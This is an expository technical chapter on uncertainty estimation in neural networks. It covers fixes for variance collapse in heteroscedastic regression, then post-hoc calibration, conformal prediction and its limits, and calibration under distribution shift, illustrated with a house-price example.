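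Collapsed variances can make the test NLL much worse. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained networks with the Gaussian NLL to predict ten properties of small molecules. For one property, an electron energy level, the average NLL on test molecules was 281. Multiplying every predicted variance by the same constant, fitted on held-out molecules, reduced it to −1.94. The variances hardly collapsed in networks that predicted house prices and the release years of songs. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that this is because training stopped before those networks fitted the training data exactly.

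### Bad predictions that get little correction

The NLL divides the mean's gradient by the predicted variance. A badly predicted house with a residual of 3 and a predicted variance of 9 therefore has a gradient of 3/9, or 1/3. A well-predicted house with a residual of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01 has a gradient of 0.1/0.01, or 10, which is 30 times as large. Under squared error (halved, so that its gradient is the residual), the gradients would be 3 and 0.1, and the badly predicted house would have the larger one by the same factor.

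If the variance has settled at the squared residual $r^2$, the NLL gradient with respect to the predicted mean has magnitude $1/|r|$, so larger errors get weaker corrections. That suits noisy data, but early in training a large residual may only mean that the network has not yet learned that region. The head raises the variance there, which weakens the correction and keeps the residual large.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, using a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit after about 100,000 updates. A network trained with the NLL still fit poorly after 10 million updates, even with different optimisers, settings and architectures.

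The network first learned roughly the best-fitting straight line, with a variance that matched the residuals. This state was locally stable because errors above and below the line balanced. The fit then improved from the left, and the variance there shrank, which gave those points more weight. Seitzer and colleagues express this weight as the probability of drawing each point for training. In the badly fitted region, that probability fell to about $10^{-5}$, compared with $10^{-3}$ under uniform sampling.

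The problem also appeared in a dataset of physical movements, where the network trained with NLL predicted high variance for some points and fitted them badly. Those points were the most important to fit well, because they recorded the non-trivial physical interactions.

### Reweighting the loss with β-NLL

Seitzer and colleagues proposed multiplying each example's loss by $v^\beta$, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The training program treats this factor as a constant when it computes gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes

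$$\frac{r}{v^{\,1-\beta}}.$$

| Training loss | Gradient for residual 3, variance 9 | Gradient for residual 0.1, variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian NLL ($\beta = 0$) | 0.33 | 10 |
| β-NLL, $\beta = 0.5$ | 1 | 1 |
| β-NLL, $\beta = 1$ | 3 | 0.1 |
| Squared error (halved) | 3 | 0.1 |

Seitzer and colleagues found that $\beta = 0.5$ generally gave the best balance between accurate means and a good likelihood. They do not think one value suits every task, because the right choice depends on whether the high-variance points are noisy or merely hard to learn. The weighted loss does not measure model quality, so developers have to monitor the ordinary NLL as well.

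β-NLL does not prevent collapse. With a residual of zero, the gradient for the variance is $1/(2v^{1-\beta})$, which still pushes the variance down. On the electron energy level, the β-NLL networks of Jordahn and colleagues scored 62 before rescaling, which is much better than 281 but still useless. Even at $\beta = 1$, the variance head also continues to alter the layers that it shares with the mean.

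### Shielding the mean from the variance

Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, call a network with a variance head "faithful" if its mean predictions are at least as accurate as those of the same network trained without the head. They guarantee this by multiplying the mean's gradient by the variance, which cancels the division by the variance and leaves the squared-error gradient, and by stopping the variance head's gradients from reaching the shared layers. With the same random seed, the mean then gets exactly the same updates as under squared error alone.

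They tested this on eleven small public datasets, with outcomes scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary NLL matched the lowest root mean squared error on one dataset, β-NLL with $\beta = 0.5$ on seven, and faithful training on all eleven. On the ship dataset, the error was 0.533 with the ordinary NLL, 0.159 with β-NLL at 0.5, and 0.025 with faithful training. Both changes were needed, since using either one alone gave errors of 0.207 and 0.581 on the same dataset.

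The same guarantee prevents a faithful network from predicting the mean better than a squared-error network, which β-NLL sometimes did. When Stirn and colleagues predicted how strongly gene-silencing molecules work, β-NLL's error on one dataset was 0.272, compared with 0.279 for squared error. Cataldo found that electricity price forecasts mostly improved with a second output, and attributes such gains to the network adjusting its point estimates for the variability in the data.

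Faithful training does not prevent collapse either. On the Boston house price data, the faithful network had an average NLL of 17.4, compared with 0.97 for a network trained on squared error with its variance fixed at 1.

Jiang and colleagues train the mean with squared error and the variance with an NLL whose residual is held constant. They reduce the variance loss's influence on the shared layers to a tenth of its full strength rather than blocking it completely, because they were concerned that blocking it would keep the network from learning features that describe the noise. Their whole method improved the share of variation explained by 9.6% with 45.6% fewer labels on their main simulated dataset, but it also changes how samples are selected, so this result does not isolate the effect of the training loss.

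### Changing what the network outputs

Immer, Palumbo and colleagues, in *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, keep the Gaussian likelihood but have the network output its natural parameters instead of the mean $\mu$ and variance $v$:

$$\eta_1 = \frac{\mu}{v}, \qquad \eta_2 = -\frac{1}{2v}.$$

The gradients of the NLL are then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \eta_1} = \mu - y, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \eta_2} = \mu^2 + v - y^2.$$

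Neither gradient is divided by the variance, so the house with a residual of 3 and a variance of 9 has a gradient of 3 for $\eta_1$, the same as under squared error. *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (2022) gives another reason to use $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. It computes $\eta_2$ as $-\tfrac{1}{2}e^{s}$, where $s$ is the raw network output, so weight decay pulls $s$ towards zero and the variance towards 1, a sensible default for data scaled to unit variance.

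The disadvantage is that both outputs now determine the mean, which equals $v\eta_1$. A given change in $\eta_1$ moves the mean in proportion to the variance, so the mean learns slowly where the variance is tiny. In nearly noise-free data, $\eta_1$ must also become very large, reaching 40,000 for a mean of 4 and a variance of 0.0001.

In the particle-physics tests in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), natural parameters made training more stable but gave the least accurate predictions on data without noise. The ordinary heteroscedastic loss gave the most accurate predictions on that data, followed by squared error. Natural parameters did not prevent collapse in the molecular tests of Jordahn and colleagues, where the network for the electron energy level had a negative log-likelihood of 264 before rescaling.

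### Separate penalties for the mean and the variance

Wong-Toi and colleagues use one network for the mean, with weights $\theta$, and another for the precision (one divided by the variance), with weights $\phi$. Each has its own penalty:

$$\rho\, L + (1-\rho)\big[\gamma \lVert\theta\rVert^2 + (1-\gamma)\lVert\phi\rVert^2\big].$$

A larger $\rho$ gives more weight to the data and less to the penalties, and $\gamma$ is the share of the penalty that falls on the mean. Both lie between 0 and 1, so a grid search can cover every combination. Wong-Toi and colleagues found five kinds of solution:

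| Penalty on the mean | Penalty on the precision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | Very strong | Mean and variance are both constant |
| Strong | Moderate | The mean is flat and the variance absorbs the pattern in the data |
| Moderate | Very weak | The variance matches each training residual |
| Very weak | Any | The mean fits every point and the variance vanishes |
| Moderate | Moderate | The mean follows the pattern and the variance follows the noise |

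The useful region is fairly narrow, and some of its boundaries are sharp, so a small change in a penalty can turn a network that fits every point into one with a flat mean. The same regions appeared in simulated and real data, but at different penalty strengths.

Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, explain the pattern with a theory that replaces the two networks with smooth functions and penalises how quickly they change. They prove that the loss is unbounded below if either function is unpenalised. If only the precision is penalised, the mean can fit every point, and the precision can then grow everywhere at once without becoming less smooth. If only the mean is penalised, the precision can grow without limit wherever the mean passes through a data point. With both penalties, a solution exists if the precision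 also has an upper limit.

They advise searching only along the line $\rho = 1 - \gamma$, which passes through the useful region, but this still requires training a network at each point. Jordahn and colleagues object that this often takes too much compute for large models. They also question whether developers should penalise the mean at all, because very large networks can keep improving on new data after they fit the training data exactly.

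### A prior on the variance

Penalties on the weights act on the variance indirectly. A Bayesian alternative puts a prior directly on the precision of each observation. Take a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 2, a common prior for positive quantities. After one observation with residual $r$, the posterior is a gamma distribution with shape 2.5 and rate $2 + r^2/2$, and the expected variance is

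$$\frac{2 + r^2/2}{1.5}.$$

With the prior, a house with a residual of 0 gets a variance of 1.33 instead of 0, and one with a residual of 3 gets 4.33 instead of 9. This counteracts both the collapse of variances to zero and the inflated variances that stall learning. Averaging over the unknown precision also turns the Gaussian into a Student t-distribution, which gives more probability to large errors.

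*Variational Variance* (2020) trains a network to approximate posteriors over the variance. The benefit depends on a well-chosen prior, which adds settings to tune. A prior also does not remove the gradient problem entirely, since the two changes proposed by Stirn and colleagues still substantially improved the performance of networks with a Student distribution.

This prior describes uncertainty about the noise level, and the network's weights can stay fixed. *Cooperative Bayesian and variance networks disentangle aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties* (2025) instead trains a variance network together with a mean network that has a distribution over its weights. It reports better mean predictions and a separation of the two kinds of uncertainty.

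### Features that the mean does not need

Suppose that houses advertised without photographs sell for the same average price as other houses, but over a wider range. A network trained only to predict the price has no reason to carry information about photographs into its last layer. A variance head attached there cannot recover it. Jordahn and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data of the form

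$$y = a x_1 + b x_2^2\, \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The mean depends only on $x_1$ and the variance only on $x_2$. Faithful training is particularly exposed to this problem because it stops the variance head from shaping the shared layers.

Smoothness limits how confident a classifier can be near the boundary between two classes. If its score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, then an input half a unit from the boundary has a score of at most 1 and a probability of at most 73%. In a regressor, a smooth mean does not limit the variance in this way.

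The last layer's features can also contain information that the variance head cannot use. A typical head takes a weighted sum of these features and makes it positive, so its output can only rise in one direction and fall in the opposite one. It therefore cannot represent a variance that grows in every direction away from a central region.

### Fitting the variance afterwards

Jordahn and colleagues address all three problems by training the mean network with squared error and freezing it before they fit any variances. For each of several layers, they then fit a linear variance head on held-out data, with the Gaussian NLL as the loss. The final prediction is an equally weighted mixture of Gaussians, one per head, all centred on the network's prediction, so its variance is the average of the heads' variances.

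The variance heads are trained on errors from data that the mean network did not fit, so they have no exactly fitted points at which to push the variance towards zero. They cannot harm the mean because its network is frozen, and they read the earlier layers, which may contain information that the last layer has lost. In 1994, Nix and Weigend also fitted the variance on held-out data on top of a frozen shallow network, but they then trained the mean and variance jointly.

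The comparison covered thirteen tasks. Ten were to predict molecular properties from QM9, a dataset of small molecules, with 110,000 molecules for training, 10,000 held out and 10,381 for testing. The other three were to predict a person's age from a photograph, house prices in California and the release years of songs. The competing networks learned the mean and variance together, and Jordahn and colleagues then rescaled their variances by one constant fitted on the same held-out data. The table gives test NLLs for six of the tasks, and lower is better.

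| Task | Constant variance | Ordinary NLL, before rescaling | Ordinary NLL, rescaled | Best jointly trained network, rescaled | Heads fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron energy level (HOMO) | −1.69 | 281 | −1.94 | −1.94 | −1.96 |
| Internal energy | −2.84 | 27.8 | −2.86 | −2.99 | −3.45 |
| Polarisability | −0.41 | 127 | −1.36 | −1.40 | −1.04 |
| Age from a photograph | 3.43 | 27.4 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.25 |
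| Californian house prices | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Release year of songs | 3.60 | 3.43 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The heads fitted afterwards had the lowest NLL on ten of the thirteen tasks, although some margins were tiny. The gains were clearest on four closely related energies, including the internal energy. On those four, the jointly trained networks had learned almost constant variances, which rescaling could not make informative.

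The method beat the jointly trained networks on internal energy even with only 200 held-out molecules, about 0.2% of the size of the training set. This robustness depended on averaging the heads. For another property, heads on the last layer alone had an average NLL of 38.2 over three runs, compared with −1.48 for the mixture.

Jordahn and colleagues replaced the linear head on the last layer with a small neural network. This closed the gap to the best earlier layer on ten of the thirteen tasks and narrowed it on another. On these eleven tasks, the last layer still held much of the relevant information, but not in linear form. The results on the other two tasks, a molecular enthalpy and the ages, are consistent with the last layer having lost information. The small networks also failed badly unless their weight decay was well chosen.

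For one of the energies, variance heads fitted on features from a network with random, untrained weights reached an NLL of −3.12 at the best setting. Heads on trained features did better, at −3.46, while the best jointly trained network reached only −2.98. On that task, fitting to held-out errors mattered at least as much as having good features.

Jordahn and colleagues then applied the method to UMA and AllScAIP, two large interatomic potentials (networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms). Both had been trained on 100 million molecules, so retraining them with a variance head was not feasible. In each of three repetitions, they fitted the heads on 10,000 examples and tested them on another 10,000.

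| Test NLL | UMA | AllScAIP |
|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | 0.290 | −0.354 |
| One head on all layers together | 2.07 | −1.59 |
| Mixture of one head per layer | −1.36 | −1.94 |

The mixture gave the correct energy roughly five times the probability density that a constant variance did, on a geometric average. Discarding the predictions with the highest variance reduced the average error almost as fast as discarding those with the largest actual errors. The single head on all layers was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.105 on UMA compared with 0.133 for the mixture, but its NLL there was worse than that of a constant variance.

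### Where the method lost

On Californian house prices, β-NLL had an NLL of 0.434 and faithful training 0.494, both better than the 0.519 of the heads fitted afterwards. β-NLL was also slightly better on the release years. On polarisability, the problem was the squared-error network's poor mean, which variance heads fitted later cannot correct. Its average error was 0.077, compared with 0.044 for the network trained with the ordinary NLL.

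The mixture's intervals also tended to be too wide. Its 90% intervals contained 94.3% of outcomes on average across the thirteen tasks, and its 80% intervals contained 88.6%.

The heads fitted afterwards had a more serious weakness on unfamiliar molecules. Jordahn and colleagues measured how often a molecule from another dataset received a higher predicted variance than a QM9 test molecule, where 50% is chance. On the internal energy, the heads fitted afterwards scored 71%, while those trained with the ordinary NLL scored 92%. The heads fitted afterwards did much worse on the four energies where they had their largest advantage in NLL, but better on some other properties, such as the electron energy level (87% against 68%). A good NLL on familiar molecules therefore did not guarantee higher variance on unfamiliar ones.

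### Are the optimisation problems real?

Jordahn and colleagues found that the ordinary NLL mostly did not damage the mean, although they had expected it to because earlier papers had reported this. When training continued until the mean stopped improving, all the methods had similar average errors. The ordinary NLL was 4% to 7% worse than squared error on the four energies, but about 5% better on the electron energy level and on house prices. The predicted variances were much too small, but they usually ranked the predictions correctly, so a single constant could correct them.

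They suspect that earlier studies stopped training when the validation NLL was lowest. This is plausible, because collapsing variances can make the validation NLL rise long before the mean is fully trained. A developer who stops at the minimum keeps an undertrained mean and may blame the loss function for it.

The explanation does not cover all the earlier evidence. The network that Seitzer and colleagues trained on a sine wave still fit poorly after 10 million updates, a hundred times as many as training with squared error took. That example has very little noise and one input, so the contrast between fitted and unfitted regions is unusually sharp. Stirn and colleagues found large errors on real data, but their datasets and networks were much smaller than those of Jordahn and colleagues. The gradient problem therefore appears real but does not seem to affect large networks much on standard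 datasets.

Average errors can also hide failures on rare examples. In a simulation by Stirn and colleagues, 498 points lay close together and two lay apart. A network trained with the ordinary NLL fitted the main group quickly, but it raised the variance at one of the isolated points and never learned to predict it. β-NLL with β = 0.5 did not completely solve this, but β-NLL with β = 1 and faithful training did.

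Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, report the same problem in datasets where some outcomes are rare, such as photographs of very old people. They multiply the squared-error gradient by $1 + w\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the predicted standard deviation and $w$ is larger for rarer outcomes. With $w = 1$, the house with a residual of 3 and a variance of 9 gets a gradient of 12, compared with 1/3 under the NLL. Their method had the best results for rare outcomes on two of their three error measures in three benchmarks. It also uses a separate technique to organise the network's features, so it is unclear how much the gradient change contributed. A drawback of giving high-variance examples more weight is that blurred photographs and wrong labels gain influence along with rare cases.

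An agency that cares about windmills can test for the problem by training a second copy of the network with squared error and comparing the two networks' errors on unusual houses separately. If the copy does better on them, the agency can keep the copy's mean predictions and fit the variance afterwards. With only two or three windmills in the held-out data, though, the fitted variances would mostly reflect errors on ordinary houses.

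## What does calibration after training repair, and what does it leave?

Post-hoc calibration adjusts a trained network's stated uncertainty using held-out data, without changing its weights. It needs little computation and can make probabilities and error bars right on average for inputs like the held-out ones. They can still be wrong for individual inputs, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, and the adjustment often fails when new inputs differ from the held-out data.

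### Adjusting a classifier's probabilities

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) introduced temperature scaling, a calibration method. Its single parameter, the temperature $T$, rescales the class scores and is unrelated to the temperature of a Bayesian sampler.

1. Freeze the network and compute the scores $z_i$ for every held-out house.
2. Find the $T > 0$ that gives the lowest NLL on the held-out labels:

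$$\hat T = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\sum_i \log \mathrm{softmax}(z_i / T)_{y_i}.$$

3. Divide the scores of every new house by $\hat T$ before applying the softmax.

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them apart. The highest-scoring class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Written in terms of $1/T$, the loss is convex, and Guo and colleagues could find its minimum in about ten steps. Setting the derivative to zero shows what the fit achieves:

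$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \sum_i \sum_k p_{ik}\, z_{ik}.$$

Averaged over the held-out set, the score of the class that occurred equals the expected score under the probabilities $p_{ik}$. This single condition does not ensure that the probabilities match the observed frequencies at each level of confidence.

Platt scaling suits yes-or-no questions with a single score $z$. It replaces the probability by

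$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}$$

and fits $a$ and $b$ by held-out NLL. Temperature scaling is the case $a = 1/T$, $b = 0$. At the best $b$, the average of $q$ equals the observed share of "yes", so Platt scaling can also correct a network that leans towards one answer.

Isotonic regression assumes no formula for the correction, only that a higher score never gets a lower probability.

1. Sort the held-out houses by score and treat each label, 0 or 1, as a block of its own.
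2. Whenever a block has a higher average than the next one, merge the two. Repeat until the averages never fall.
3. Give a new house the average of the block in which its score lands.

If five sorted houses have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, isotonic regression gives them the probabilities 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Each block's probability equals its observed frequency, so the fit is perfectly calibrated on the held-out houses. But it assigns a probability of 1 based on only two sales, so isotonic regression needs many more labels than the other two methods.

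All three methods assume that the held-out data and future data come from the same distribution. Guo and colleagues tested them on photographs and documents where this assumption held. The table gives the ECE in percent for five of their networks. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the scores by a full matrix and adds an offset, is the most flexible method in the table.

| Data and network | Before | Temperature | Isotonic | Matrix |
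|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), 5 layers | 4.85 | 2.02 | 2.35 | 13.24 |
| CIFAR-100, 110 layers | 16.53 | 1.26 | 4.99 | 25.49 |
| ImageNet, 152 layers | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.77 | did not converge |
| 20 News (news articles) | 8.02 | 4.11 | 5.52 | 9.10 |
| Reuters (news articles) | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 1.58 |

Matrix scaling overfitted because it has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes, and the held-out set had 5,000 images. When Guo and colleagues gave each class its own temperature, the fitted values were nearly equal. The networks were overconfident by roughly the same factor across classes, so a single temperature can correct the overconfidence.

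Miscalibration arises during training. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still lower the training NLL by enlarging its scores. In one run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while the test NLL rose. Guo and colleagues found that ECE was higher in deeper or wider networks and with weaker weight decay, but they do not claim to have shown the cause.

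### Equal confidence, different accuracy

Suppose the agency's network gives a 90% chance of a sale within a month to every home in two equally common groups, terraced houses and converted barns. In that time, 95% of the terraced houses sell but only 55% of the barns, so 75% sell overall.

| | Terraced houses | Barns | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability before scaling | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
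| Share that sell | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Stated probability with $T = 2$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Remaining error | 0.20 too low | 0.20 too high | 0 |

A probability of 0.90 corresponds to a score of 2.20. Halving the score gives 1.10, or a probability of 0.75, which matches the overall accuracy, so $T = 2$ is the best temperature. It lowers the NLL from 0.65 to 0.56 and the ECE from 0.15 to zero. Correct probabilities for each group would give an NLL of 0.44. Scaling makes calibration worse for the terraced houses, whose stated probability was 5 points too low at 0.90 and is 20 points too low at 0.75.

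A better choice of temperature would not help, because the calibrator receives only the scores and so gives houses with equal scores equal probabilities. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and matrix scaling have the same limitation. The description of the house distinguishes a barn from a terraced house, and the network's earlier layers may too, but none of these methods uses that information.

In a yes-or-no classifier, temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive $a$ preserve the order of the scores, so they cannot correct a wrong ranking. If the network gives a windmill 99% and a terraced house 90%, the windmill still gets the higher probability at every temperature.

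### Adjusting a regressor's error bars

The simplest correction for a regressor multiplies every predicted variance $v_i$ by one constant $c$. With residuals $r_i$ on $n$ held-out houses, the part of the Gaussian NLL that depends on $c$ is

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{r_i^2}{2 c v_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log c\right), \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad \hat c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{v_i}.$$

After the rescaling, squared errors on the held-out houses equal the predicted variances on average. Jordahn and colleagues used this rescaling on their jointly trained networks. It works well when the variances are all wrong by the same factor.

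Suppose instead that the network predicts a standard deviation of 10,000 euros for both terraced houses and barns, but the true value is 10,000 for terraced houses and 30,000 for barns. Then $\hat c = (1 + 9)/2 = 5$, and the 95% interval becomes about ±44,000 euros. It covers practically every terraced house but only 86% of the barns. Overall coverage is 93% rather than 95% because the combined errors of the two groups do not follow a Gaussian.

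Quantile recalibration drops the Gaussian shape.

1. For each held-out house, compute the level $u_i$ at which the actual price falls in the predicted distribution. A price at the predicted median has $u_i = 0.5$.
2. Let $R(p)$ be the share of held-out houses with $u_i \le p$. For a calibrated network, $R(p)$ is close to $p$.
3. To find a price that a share $p$ of houses stay below, look up the level $p'$ at which $R(p') = p$ and use the network's quantile at $p'$.

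If only 80% of prices lie below the predicted 90% quantile, and 90% lie below the predicted 97% quantile, the agency uses the 97% quantile when it wants a 90% limit. With many held-out houses from the same distribution, the share of prices below each corrected limit is close to the stated share. In the example with barns, the 95% interval would widen to about ±49,000 euros and cover 95% of houses overall, with coverage of nearly 100% for terraced houses and 90% for barns.

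### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

Quantile recalibration is only approximately right for a finite held-out set. Split conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds exactly for any number of held-out examples. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the technique needs no assumptions at all about the model and only minimal ones about the data. For coverage of at least $1 - \alpha$:

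1. Set aside $n$ labelled houses that played no part in training.
2. Compute a score for each that is larger for worse predictions, such as the absolute error $s_i = |y_i - f(x_i)|$.
3. Let $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest score. If $k > n$, set $\hat q$ to infinity.
4. For a new house, predict the interval $f(x) \pm \hat q$.

With 99 held-out houses and a target of 90%, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 52,000 euros, every interval extends 52,000 euros on either side of the prediction.

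The proof uses only exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the $n$ held-out houses and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. Suppose first that no two scores are equal. The rank of the new house's score among all $n + 1$ scores is then equally likely to be any number from 1 to $n+1$. The new score is at most $\hat q$ exactly when its rank is $k$ or lower, so

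$$P(s_{n+1} \le \hat q) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

Rounding up adds less than $1/(n+1)$ to the coverage, and ties between scores can only increase it. The argument does not depend on the quality of the network. A bad network makes larger errors, so its intervals are wider, but they have the same coverage guarantee.

For a classifier, the score can be one minus the probability of the correct class. If $\hat q$ is 0.80, the prediction set contains every price band with a probability of at least 0.20. A house with probabilities 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 gets one band, and a house with 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 gets all three.

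This guarantee is an average over houses and over possible held-out sets. With 99 held-out houses, the true coverage varies from set to set around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The average over houses can hide larger differences in coverage between kinds of houses. If windmills make up 5% of sales, intervals that cover 94.7% of ordinary houses and no windmills still have 90% coverage overall.

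Dividing the error by the standard deviation from a variance head gives intervals whose width depends on the house, and the coverage proof is unchanged. This helps if the head predicts larger standard deviations for houses that are harder to price, but coverage is still guaranteed only on average over all houses. The agency can also compute a separate $\hat q$ for each type of house, which guarantees coverage within each type. Each type then needs its own labels, at least 9 for a finite 90% interval and 19 for a 95% interval. With only two or three windmills on record, the interval for windmills is infinitely wide.

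### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every house

A house buyer cares how reliable a prediction is for one particular house. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) make the same point about predictions for individuals in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, and note that exact guarantees for individual cases are impossible without assumptions about the distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) traces this result to earlier work by Vovk, Lei and Wasserman.

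This is because a finite sample gives no information about a small enough region. Suppose a method did guarantee 90% coverage at every possible house, whatever the distribution of houses and prices. Take one house $x_0$, described by continuous features such as exact floor area, and any price $y^*$, however implausible. Now imagine a second world identical to the real one except that all houses within a tiny region around $x_0$ sell for exactly $y^*$.

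If that region contains one house in a billion, a sample of 10,000 sales has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one. The method therefore almost always receives the same data in both worlds and returns the same interval for $x_0$. In the second world, the interval must contain $y^*$ at least 90% of the time, so in the real world it must do so almost as often. But $y^*$ was arbitrary, so the interval must contain any given price about 90% of the time. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) states that, with continuous features, a method with such a guarantee must produce a trivial prediction set.

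An assumption can remove the obstacle, such as that the distribution of prices changes smoothly with floor area, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. Coverage within types chosen in advance is also possible, because each type has a fixed share of sales and a large enough sample will include sales of every type.

### When the inputs change

Exchangeability fails if the agency moves to a new region or starts valuing unusual houses. In the one-weight price model, a conformal 95% interval calibrated on sales at $x = \pm 1$ would extend about 2.15 on either side of the prediction on average. At $x = 10$, it would cover only about 36% of outcomes, compared with 33% for the plug-in interval.

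In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They fitted temperatures on ordinary held-out images and tested on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE for mild distortion, but the ECE rose significantly as distortion grew. Scaled networks still did better than unscaled ones, and methods that average over several weight settings tended to do better than both.

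Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in a dataset of 37 million online adverts by replacing categories in the data with random ones. On the shifted data, temperature scaling worsened the network's Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. A temperature below 1, which corrects underconfidence on familiar data, can have this effect because it also makes wrong predictions more confident.

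More recent tests gave similar results. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial photographs, keeping the networks' weights frozen and training only a small classifier on top of each. They fitted the temperature on 400 clear images and then added simulated cloud at five levels. At the third level, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and the table shows the networks' ECE, grouped by the kind of images they were pretrained on.

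| | Clear images, before scaling | Cloud, before scaling | Cloud, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

The networks needed little temperature correction on clear images, which probably explains why temperature scaling made so little difference under cloud. A network's calibration on clear images also barely predicted its calibration under cloud, with a rank correlation of 0.07 between the two ECEs. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy less as the cloud grew heavier, and eventually not at all.

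### Carrying a correction from one task to another

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied language models that judge other models' answers by stating the probability that each is correct. They fitted corrections on one of eight tasks, such as arithmetic or coding, and applied them to another. The table covers 448 such transfers with eight judges, whose uncorrected Brier scores averaged 0.414.

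| Correction | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Transfers that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | the old task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | the old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | all tasks except the new one | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 examples of the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Each task had only 24 test examples, so results for single transfers are noisy, but the averages support using a simple correction and a few labels from the new task. For four stronger judges, whose probabilities were better to begin with, Platt scaling fitted on the old task made their probabilities worse in 55% of transfers.

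A developer needs some labels from the new task unless they can justify an assumption about how the tasks are related. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a case in which all new examples look identical, and the answers being judged could be right either 25% or 75% of the time. Without labels, any procedure must give the same probability in both situations, so it will be off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

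A common assumption is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the outcomes for any given input do not. The developer can then weight the held-out examples to match the new mix. If windmills rise from 1% of held-out houses to 20% of new ones, each held-out windmill counts 20 times and every other house about 0.8 times. Afrin and Shihab confirmed that this weighting works on simulated shifts. It made no difference between their real tasks, because the texts of the two tasks had almost no overlap, and a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly.

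### Language models that lose calibration in fine-tuning

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned language models on multiple-choice questions. The ECE was lowest early in fine-tuning and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. After full fine-tuning on difficult science questions, Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, had 81.3% accuracy and an ECE of 17.2%.

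They also fine-tuned the model on easy science questions and tested it elsewhere.

| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Easy science | 92.8% | 6.5% |
| Difficult science | 79.8% | 18.3% |
| Common sense | 72.1% | 25.4% |

If all of the error is overconfidence, average confidence is the sum of the two columns, or 99%, 98% and 97%. Accuracy fell by 21 percentage points, while confidence barely changed. Fitting a temperature on the easy questions would target an average confidence near 93%, which is still far too high for the common-sense questions.

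Xie and colleagues propose preventing the damage during training. They keep a frozen copy of the model from an early stage and penalise the final model for moving away from the copy's predictions. A similar penalty uses the copy's internal features. This reduced the ECE on difficult science questions from 17.2% to 3.6%, with 80.9% accuracy. For the model fine-tuned on easy questions, it halved the ECE on common-sense questions, an unfamiliar task, to a still substantial 12.5%.

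### Temperatures that depend on the input

Another response to shift is to vary the temperature by input. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) fits a temperature for each of several known domains and learns to predict one for a new input from the network's features. This can give the barns and the terraced houses different temperatures if the held-out data include both and the features distinguish them.

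Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, use a measure of how familiar an input is, namely the density of similar features in the training data. They apply it to networks that detect cars, pedestrians and other objects around a vehicle. If $d$ is the familiarity of an input relative to the calibration data, its temperature is

$$T(d) = T\,\big(1 + \gamma \tanh(s\, d)\big),$$

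where $s$ sets how strongly familiarity matters and $\gamma$ limits its effect. They extend the same idea to the predicted variances of an object's position and size. Their method gave better calibration than standard post-hoc methods for both a camera-based and a laser-based detector, on ordinary data and under shift.

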